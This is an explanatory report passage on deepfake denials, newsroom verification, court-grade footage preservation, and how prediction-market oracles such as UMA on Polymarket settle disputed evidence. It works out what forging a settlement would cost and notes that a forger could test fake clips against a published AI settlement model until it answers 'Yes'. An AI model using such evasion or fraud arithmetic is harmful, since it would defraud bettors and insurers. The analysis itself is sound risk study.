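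In the remaining study, which used only text, claiming that the story was fake beat an apology by 0.10 and a plain denial by 0.06, though the lead over a denial could easily be chance. Politicians may therefore gain mostly from denying things, as they always have, and only a little from the existence of fakes. In another experiment, the same researchers found that fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

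A newer experiment found that claiming a genuine video was a deepfake had a large effect. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read either a claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

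This result may be less worrying for newsrooms than it sounds, because nobody in the experiment saw the politician stay silent. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so much of the gap may reflect the damage done by confessing. The researchers attributed only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference to belief that the video was manipulated. The experiment took place in early 2024, before the best current generators existed, so today's viewers may be more willing to believe such a denial. Nobody has yet repeated the larger American experiments with them.

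### Publishing, waiting and correcting

A judge must admit a recording or exclude it. An editor can publish part of what a clip seems to show, attribute the rest to somebody, or wait a day. By mid-March 2026 the evidence about Minab supported different wording for different statements:

| Statement | Evidence | Reasonable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Someone filmed the missile beside the school | Bellingcat and the AP each matched the video to satellite images | State it as fact |
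| The missile was a Tomahawk | Experts identified it from a poor-quality video | Attribute it to a named expert |
| The United States fired it | No other country in the war had Tomahawks | "Likely" |
| The same attack hit the school | Smoke near the school, but no video of that strike yet | "Likely", with a note of what is missing |

In GBH's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), NPR told readers that the picture quality made the munition hard to identify, and attributed the Tomahawk identification to Jeffrey Lewis, a professor of global security. The *New York Times* later reported on photos of missile fragments with American serial numbers, but warned that Iranian state media had posted the photos and that nobody could confirm where the fragments came from, according to OSMP's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* (2026).

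Caveats like these are useful because they specify which fact is in doubt. "We could not independently verify this video" is less useful because readers can't tell whether nobody has checked the clip or journalists have already confirmed where and when it was filmed.

Whether to wait depends partly on how well a correction works. Dan (*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, 2025) tested 2,085 people and found that fake scandal videos damaged politicians' reputations, and that journalists' fact checks reduced the damage. But a study described by Petrova (*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, 2026) found that fact checks don't undo all the damage. So an editor with an unverified clip that accuses a named person has good reason to wait. In the school case, though, false explanations were circulating within a day, and waiting would have left them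 unanswered. The New Lines reporter published the place and date two days after the strike and left open who was responsible.

### Signed footage

A news desk can use content credentials to check the signature on a photographer's file, and a publisher can sign its own reports so that viewers can recognise a forgery that carries its logo. A valid signature doesn't show that a report is accurate. If ZDF had signed its ICE report, which included a Sora clip, the signature would still have been valid.

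Unsigned footage also becomes more suspect as more genuine footage carries signatures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to the liar's dividend, which it treats as the probability that an unsigned recording is fake even though it has passed a detector.

The model uses assumed figures and doesn't measure what voters think, but it suggests that as news organisations sign more of their own footage, people will find it easier to dismiss a bystander's unsigned clip. A newsroom can partly offset this by publishing its checks next to the clip.

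### Keeping footage fit for a court

Footage that a newsroom verifies in an afternoon may become evidence in a war crimes trial years later, after the original post has disappeared. Alexa Koenig, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero that quick reporting can preserve a record that gives investigators critical clues.

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, sets out how to do this properly. A summary, *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), lists six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. News desks already do most of these, but they are more likely to skimp on preservation because a screenshot is enough for a story.

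An investigator who expects a trial should save the video file and the page it came from, note the web address and the time, compute a hash, and record everyone who handles the copy afterwards. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* warns that a court can't rely on material to establish facts if someone collected or preserved it by unsound methods. Like India's certificates, the hash can't show whether the first upload was fake.

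*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, uses "synthetic doubt" for a challenge based on the mere possibility that AI made an item of evidence. For example, a commander facing a video of him giving an unlawful order might say that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim can help him because the prosecution may have to spend time answering it. If a newsroom kept its original download, its satellite comparisons and the name of the person who filmed the video, the prosecution could use them to respond.

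## How do automated oracles settle bets and contracts on disputed evidence?

A program that holds a pool of bets has to pay one side, while an editor who doubts a clip can wait a day or publish only the part that checks out. The program can't examine the clip, so it pays according to what its oracle reports. Polymarket uses UMA as the oracle for its bets on events.

### Why the program has to be told

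Polymarket's bets run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement by running the same programs on the same recorded inputs. If a program could open a news site, the computers would load the page at slightly different moments, and some might see a different headline and disagree about who had won. An outside source, called an oracle, therefore has to write the answer into the ledger, which is why *Inside UMA Oracle*, a guide by the software company Rock'n'Block, calls oracles a core part of prediction markets.

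Designers have several ways to supply the answer:

| Design | Who supplies the answer | What it suits | How a false answer gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data feed | A data company's computers | Prices, temperatures | Someone moves the real price or interferes with a sensor |
| Named source | A website, agency or company chosen in advance | Official results, company filings | Someone alters the source, or its staff make a mistake |
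| Human committee | Staff or an appointed panel | Unusual events | Members misjudge the evidence or have money at stake |
| Optimistic oracle | Whoever proposes an answer, unless someone disputes it | Large numbers of ordinary questions | Nobody objects in time, or the voters get it wrong |
| AI model | A language model that reads news reports | Questions with answers in published text | A planted story or forged picture misleads the model |

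A signature on a data feed, like one on a photograph, shows who sent a number and that nobody changed it on the way. Chainlink and Pyth, two large feed providers, also combine readings from several sources. *Resolution Patterns*, a guide for developers on the Sui blockchain, notes that price feeds don't report whether a team won or an event occurred, so people usually decide those questions.

Many markets combine designs. One current Polymarket bet is on whether anyone will use the bitcoin wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified inventor. The named source is Arkham, a company that labels wallets with their likely owners, but traders still challenged two proposals to settle the bet as "Yes", according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

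### From proposal to payout on Polymarket

Suppose traders have bet on whether a driverless taxi will hit another vehicle in one city this month, and a stranger's clip of a collision appears online. Someone proposes "Yes" as the answer and puts up a bond, typically $750, which they lose if it is wrong.

Most Polymarket markets let only approved addresses propose a market's outcome, according to PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist*, an independent reference, although Polymarket's own guide says that anyone can propose. UMA's token holders approved a contract, proposed by Poettcker (2025) in *UMIP-189*, that let Polymarket set bonds and challenge windows and choose who may propose. The first list had 37 addresses, including those of employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted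 parties* (2025). UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* now requires at least five proposals in the past six months, with more than 95% of them accurate. Anyone else can ask an approved proposer to submit a proposal. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* reported fewer bad proposals and far fewer unnecessary disputes in the first month.

Anyone may then dispute the proposal by putting up a matching bond. The usual window is two hours, though UMA's documentation says 15 minutes can be enough for a sports result. Risk Labs runs an automated review of proposals and can extend the window for any it flags until its staff decide to close it. If nobody objects, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward, and each "Yes" share pays $1.

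The first dispute only leads to a second proposal, so that one careless proposer or objector can't hold up the market for days. If someone disputes that one too, people post evidence and argue on Discord, a chat service, and then the question goes to a vote. Polymarket's guide sets no test for whether a clip is genuine, and nobody has to produce the original file or the person who filmed it.

The voters have staked UMA tokens, which means locking them up in return for rewards. Each token counts as one vote. Voters submit secret choices for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. An answer wins when 65% of all staked tokens back it. Stakers who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, lose part of their stake to the majority. A vote can roll into a later round, which delays the payout further.

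UMA and Polymarket changed parts of this system in 2026, and in July auditors reviewed a contract that connects UMA to the second version of Polymarket's markets (OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026)). Under this contract, a trusted operator has to settle each request, even when nobody has disputed it, so an operator who spots a fake clip after the dispute window closes could still hold back the payment. The auditors also note that a market could stay unresolved indefinitely if no operator acts, and they assume that every operator is honest. Bettors get another safeguard against forgery, but they have to trust a few companies more than the word "decentralised" suggests.

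Polymarket and Risk Labs had planned a larger reform, in which they would work with Eigen Labs, another blockchain company, to improve or replace the voting process. Bloomberg reported that the project was on pause, according to Cross in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

### Clear evidence, unclear questions

The disputes that have attracted the most money involved little doubt about whether a recording was real. In June 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Polymarket users traded about $237 million on whether he would wear a suit before July. The photographs were public, and many news reports called the outfit a suit, but the market settled as "No".

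The rules did not define "suit". According to PolymarketGuide's *Market Clarifications*, regular users had agreed through earlier disputes and discussions that it meant a Western-style suit, but Polymarket issued no clarification. A newcomer who read only the rules would not have known about that agreement.

Voters seem to have read the rules more generously in a market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025. It settled as "Yes" that December, although objectors said nobody had produced a newly declassified file. The same voting system can therefore pay out on little evidence in one market and not pay out in another where there is plenty.

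Late clarifications of a market's rules can matter more than the evidence. Cross describes a $175 million market on whether Strategy, the bitcoin-holding company formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company reported to the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, and the price of "Yes" jumped to 81 cents. Polymarket then added that confirmation also had to arrive before the deadline, and the price fell almost to zero. One trader said he lost $500,000. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reported that the voters confirmed "No".

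Polymarket's guide says that a clarification can't change the fundamental intent of a question. Adding a disclosure deadline to a question about a sale seems to have broken that rule. Galaxy Research, part of a cryptocurrency company, suggested fixing the criteria when a market opens. That would prevent late rewriting but wouldn't make a vague question clearer. In late 2025, traders fought over a $59 million bet on Polymarket's American launch because the company had opened the service only to a small group of testers (Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025)).

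The evidence conflicted in another case, where $12 million of bets depended on whether President Trump and Xi Jinping talked in March. Asked during the Iran war whether he had spoken to Xi about it, Trump said "I have", but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. Polymarket announced that there was no consensus of credible reporting, and dozens of UMA voters then switched to "No" (Devor 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Barron's).

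### Voters with bets of their own

Two UMA voters in the Trump–Xi dispute had also bet on "No" on Polymarket, and both voted "No". Devor then examined a random sample of 50 markets that UMA voters had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a live bet on the outcome, and all of these voters voted for the outcome they had bet on.

The *Wall Street Journal* had examined the same problem in a wider analysis, summarised in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). It found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that at least one voter had a direct stake in roughly one in five disputes. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. Devor's 72% is too far above the Journal's one in five for chance to explain the gap. The two analyses probably covered different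 periods or counted stakes differently.

Polymarket answered that voters lose part of their stake for incorrect votes, whatever bets they hold, and that only about 0.2% of its markets go to a vote. It also gave the Journal that figure, according to a report on the trading site Webull. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. He had earlier told DL News that UMA's community is generally suspicious of people with large positions in ambiguous markets.

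This defence is partly sound. Someone who believes the answer is "Yes" will bet on it and vote for it, so a matching bet and vote doesn't prove dishonesty. The penalty also works well when there is a plain fact to find, because a liar can expect to be outvoted. It works badly when the question is what "suit" means, because a vote is then "incorrect" only if it differs from the majority's, and the safest choice is to follow the largest holders. According to Cross, Bloomberg found that nine wallets held about half of the tokens used to vote on Polymarket questions over three years, and that they almost always voted together and won.

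The 0.2% figure is also less reassuring than it seems, because Polymarket runs huge numbers of quick bets on prices and sports. More than 1,150 markets had still gone to arbitration by mid-May, more than in all of 2025. The percentage also counts every market equally, so the $345 million Iran peace market that Dina described has the same weight as a bet worth a few hundred dollars.

One well-known voter, "Scout", openly bet on questions he helped to settle. UMA.rocks, a group that pools voting power, removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Journal that the alternative to conflicted traders was "morons with no conflict of interest". Other fields have knowledgeable judges without a stake, but they normally expect to be paid. In July, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that the settlement process is open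 to manipulation.

### Letting a company or an AI model decide

Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, settles all its markets itself and has the final say on every result. It operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. A spokesperson told Devor that Kalshi tries to avoid disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible event.

In February 2026, Kalshi traders bet on who would perform at the Super Bowl half-time show, and the rapper Cardi B appeared on stage without clearly performing. Kalshi decided that the result was ambiguous and paid both sides according to the last price before it stopped trading. Polymarket settled its equivalent market as "Yes", although traders on both platforms had watched the same broadcast.

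A bettor who thinks Kalshi decided wrongly can complain to a regulator and knows which company to sue. US law also bars CFTC-regulated exchanges from listing contracts that are easy to manipulate. But a fake clip would have to fool only Kalshi's staff, with no crowd of objectors to correct them, so accuracy depends heavily on how carefully they check. Like Kalshi, Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA.

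Some people would rather remove human judges. Ben Fielding, chief executive of the AI company GensynAI, argued after the Strategy dispute that only verifiable, neutral AI settlement could work at scale. UMA tried AI agents as proposers in 2025, a more modest use, since people could still dispute an agent's answer and vote on it. (UMA called one of them OOTruthBot.)

An AI model has no shares in the market, answers in seconds and can apply the same definition of "suit" every time. But outsiders can verify its result only if the operator publishes which model it uses, and a forger could then test hundreds of clips and invented news stories on a private copy until one produces "Yes". A forger can't do this with human voters. Having many computers run the model can confirm that they ran it correctly, but they would all repeat any mistake the model makes. Chatbots did badly when NewsGuard asked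 them about Sora videos, and a model that relies only on news reports inherits any error that newsrooms make.

AI models seem better suited to flagging doubtful proposals for people to examine, or to pointing out vague wording before a market opens.

### What a fake clip would have to earn

Suppose a trader buys 100,000 "Yes" shares in the taxi market at ten cents each, for $10,000. He makes a fake video of a collision, proposes "Yes" and puts up the $750 bond. If the fake succeeds, he receives $100,000 and his bond back, and if it fails, he loses $10,750. Ignoring fees and rewards, he breaks even when the chance of success is 10,750 divided by 100,750, or about 11%.

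The bond hardly affects this. Without it he would break even at exactly 10%, because that is what he paid for the shares. In general the break-even chance is (C + B) / (N + B), where C is the cost of the shares, B is the bond and N is the number of $1 shares:

| Bond | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|
| $750 | 11% |
| $10,000 | 18% |
| $50,000 | 40% |
| $100,000 | 55% |

A bond that grew with the money in the market would deter the attacker much better, but it would also keep out honest proposers who don't have $50,000 to lock up. The attack gets cheaper near the deadline. If no taxi has hit anything by the last day, "Yes" shares might cost one cent, and he would need a less than 2% chance of success to break even. But he would also need someone willing to sell him 100,000 shares, and in an obscure market there may be nobody.

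The main obstacle to getting a bet settled falsely is that other people lose money if the attempt succeeds, which gives them a reason to object. A post on UMA's forum, *Request to refund 37,875 USDC.e burned by self-disputing 86 poisoned requests*, divides each $750 into a $500 bond and a $250 fee. These figures imply that the loser of a dispute forfeits the whole $750, while the winner gains $250 and UMA's treasury keeps the rest. A bystander should therefore object only if he is more than 75% sure of winning. Someone with 5,000 "No" shares has more to protect and should object if his chance of winning is more than 12.5%, assuming one dispute decides the matter.

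That calculation is the same when the clip is genuine. A losing trader can call a real video of a collision fake, pay $750 and hope the voters hesitate. Cheap disputes protect a market against forged evidence, but they also let people profit cheaply from the liar's dividend.

The trader must also become an approved proposer or fool one. He could qualify with five correct proposals, which would take time, but he would get those bonds back. One false proposal would then remove him if he had made 20 or fewer in six months. An approved proposer he tried to fool would also risk removal for a false proposal. The forgery is harder still when market rules require a consensus of credible reporting, because it has to deceive several news desks instead of one person on Discord.

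He may be able to profit without the oracle accepting the clip. Trading continues while people argue, so he could post the clip without proposing an outcome, wait for the price to rise from ten cents to 25, and sell. He would make $15,000 with no bond at risk. In the Trump–Xi market, the price of "Yes" reached 96.5 cents with no fresh news of a call, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the votes had announced a "Yes" vote on Discord. A convincing video could presumably raise the price for an hour or two, which would give him time to sell.

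A much richer attacker could try to win the vote itself. His own stake adds to the total, so to control 65% he must stake about 1.86 times as much as everyone else together. Devor put the value of all UMA tokens at roughly $46 million. If other holders had staked $10 million (an invented figure), he would need about $18.6 million. UMA argues that the system is protected because holders must wait a week to withdraw staked tokens, and the price would collapse after a corrupt vote. If the price halved, he would lose about $9 million. Few markets have enough money at stake to justify that loss, and trading totals overstate the amount because they count a share each time it changes hands. It would probably be cheaper to win over the owners of the handful of wallets that already hold half the votes.

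### Tampering with the source

There seems to be no documented case of anyone winning a payout from an oracle with synthetic media, but such a case could have gone unnoticed. UMA says that 99.8% of its requests settle without a vote, and a fake that nobody challenged would be among them. The investigations by Barron's and the Journal looked at voters' bets, not at the evidence behind undisputed answers.

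However, people have interfered with the sources that markets use. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, acknowledged an unauthorised change to its map of the war in Ukraine. The change showed a Russian advance at the town of Myrnohrad around the time that a Polymarket bet relying on the map was due to settle. The institute removed the change but did not publicly link it to betting. In April 2026 France's weather service complained to the authorities about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket had used the sensor for bets on the weather in Paris.

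Bettors have also pressured journalists. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for the Times of Israel, wrote that gamblers had threatened him to make him change a report about an Iranian missile strike, because a bet depended on it. Threatening reporters is an easier way to corrupt a consensus of credible reporting than making a fake video.

Sometimes a trader changes the thing being measured, so the data is accurate but the bet is still manipulated. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University studied about 16,000 of Polymarket's five-minute bets on whether the price of bitcoin would rise or fall (CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026)). They found repeated bursts of bitcoin buying or selling on Binance, a large exchange, in the last seconds before a bet settled. They estimated that this trading moved about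 $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders in two months, or about $80 per bet.

In August, Polymarket switched these markets from settling on the price at a single moment to settling on Chainlink's average price over 60 seconds. Under the old rule, a trader who needed bitcoin to finish $40 higher had to push the price up by $40 for an instant. Under the new rule, if he acts only in the last five seconds, he has to push it up by $480 to raise the average by $40.

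The forum post about trapped bonds describes forged questions. Over about fifteen hours in August, someone created 7,605 copies of real Polymarket questions, identical except for one extra address at the end. An automated proposer answered 88 of them, correctly as far as the author could check, before its owner noticed that the challenge window was 31.7 years. He could get money out before 2058 only by disputing his own proposals, so he disputed 86 of them and recovered about $16,000 of the $54,000 locked up in those 86. His program had read the wording of each question without checking where it came from, and it now starts from Polymarket's own records.

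### Insurance that pays on a measurement

Parametric insurance uses the same idea as a data feed. The insurer agrees in advance to pay a fixed sum if a measurement, such as wind speed, rainfall or the length of a flight delay, crosses a threshold. Claims don't require photographs of the damage, which removes the risk of faked pictures and of detectors wrongly flagging real ones. In 2017 the insurer AXA launched Fizzy, a flight-delay policy that ran on a blockchain and paid automatically when flight data showed a delay of two hours or more. AXA closed the product in 2019.

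The measurement may not match the loss, a drawback insurers call basis risk. Jamaica had arranged a $150 million catastrophe bond, a form of parametric cover in which investors lose their money if a storm is severe enough. Hurricane Beryl caused serious damage there in July 2024, but the bond paid nothing because the air pressure at the storm's centre had not fallen far enough to meet its terms. Hurricane Melissa met the terms in October 2025, and the bond paid in full. After Beryl, a homeowner with an ordinary policy could have argued over photographs of the damage, but damage does not affect the payout under a parametric contract.

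Fraudsters can tamper with instruments instead of faking photographs. Two Colorado ranchers pleaded guilty to a scheme to tamper with rain gauges so that they would record too little rain and trigger federal crop insurance payments. The ranchers agreed to pay about $6.6 million in restitution and settlements. The gauges transmitted the false readings accurately, so a signature on the data would have passed every check.

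Insurers can make tampering with rain gauges harder by using satellite data or averaging several stations. Suppose a policy pays when rainfall falls below 60% of normal and the true figure is 80%. If the policy relies on one gauge, a fraudster has to block slightly more than a quarter of its rain. If it averages five gauges equally, covering one completely lowers the figure only to 64%, so he has to tamper with a second. A dry gauge surrounded by wet ones is also easy to notice if someone compares the readings before the program pays.
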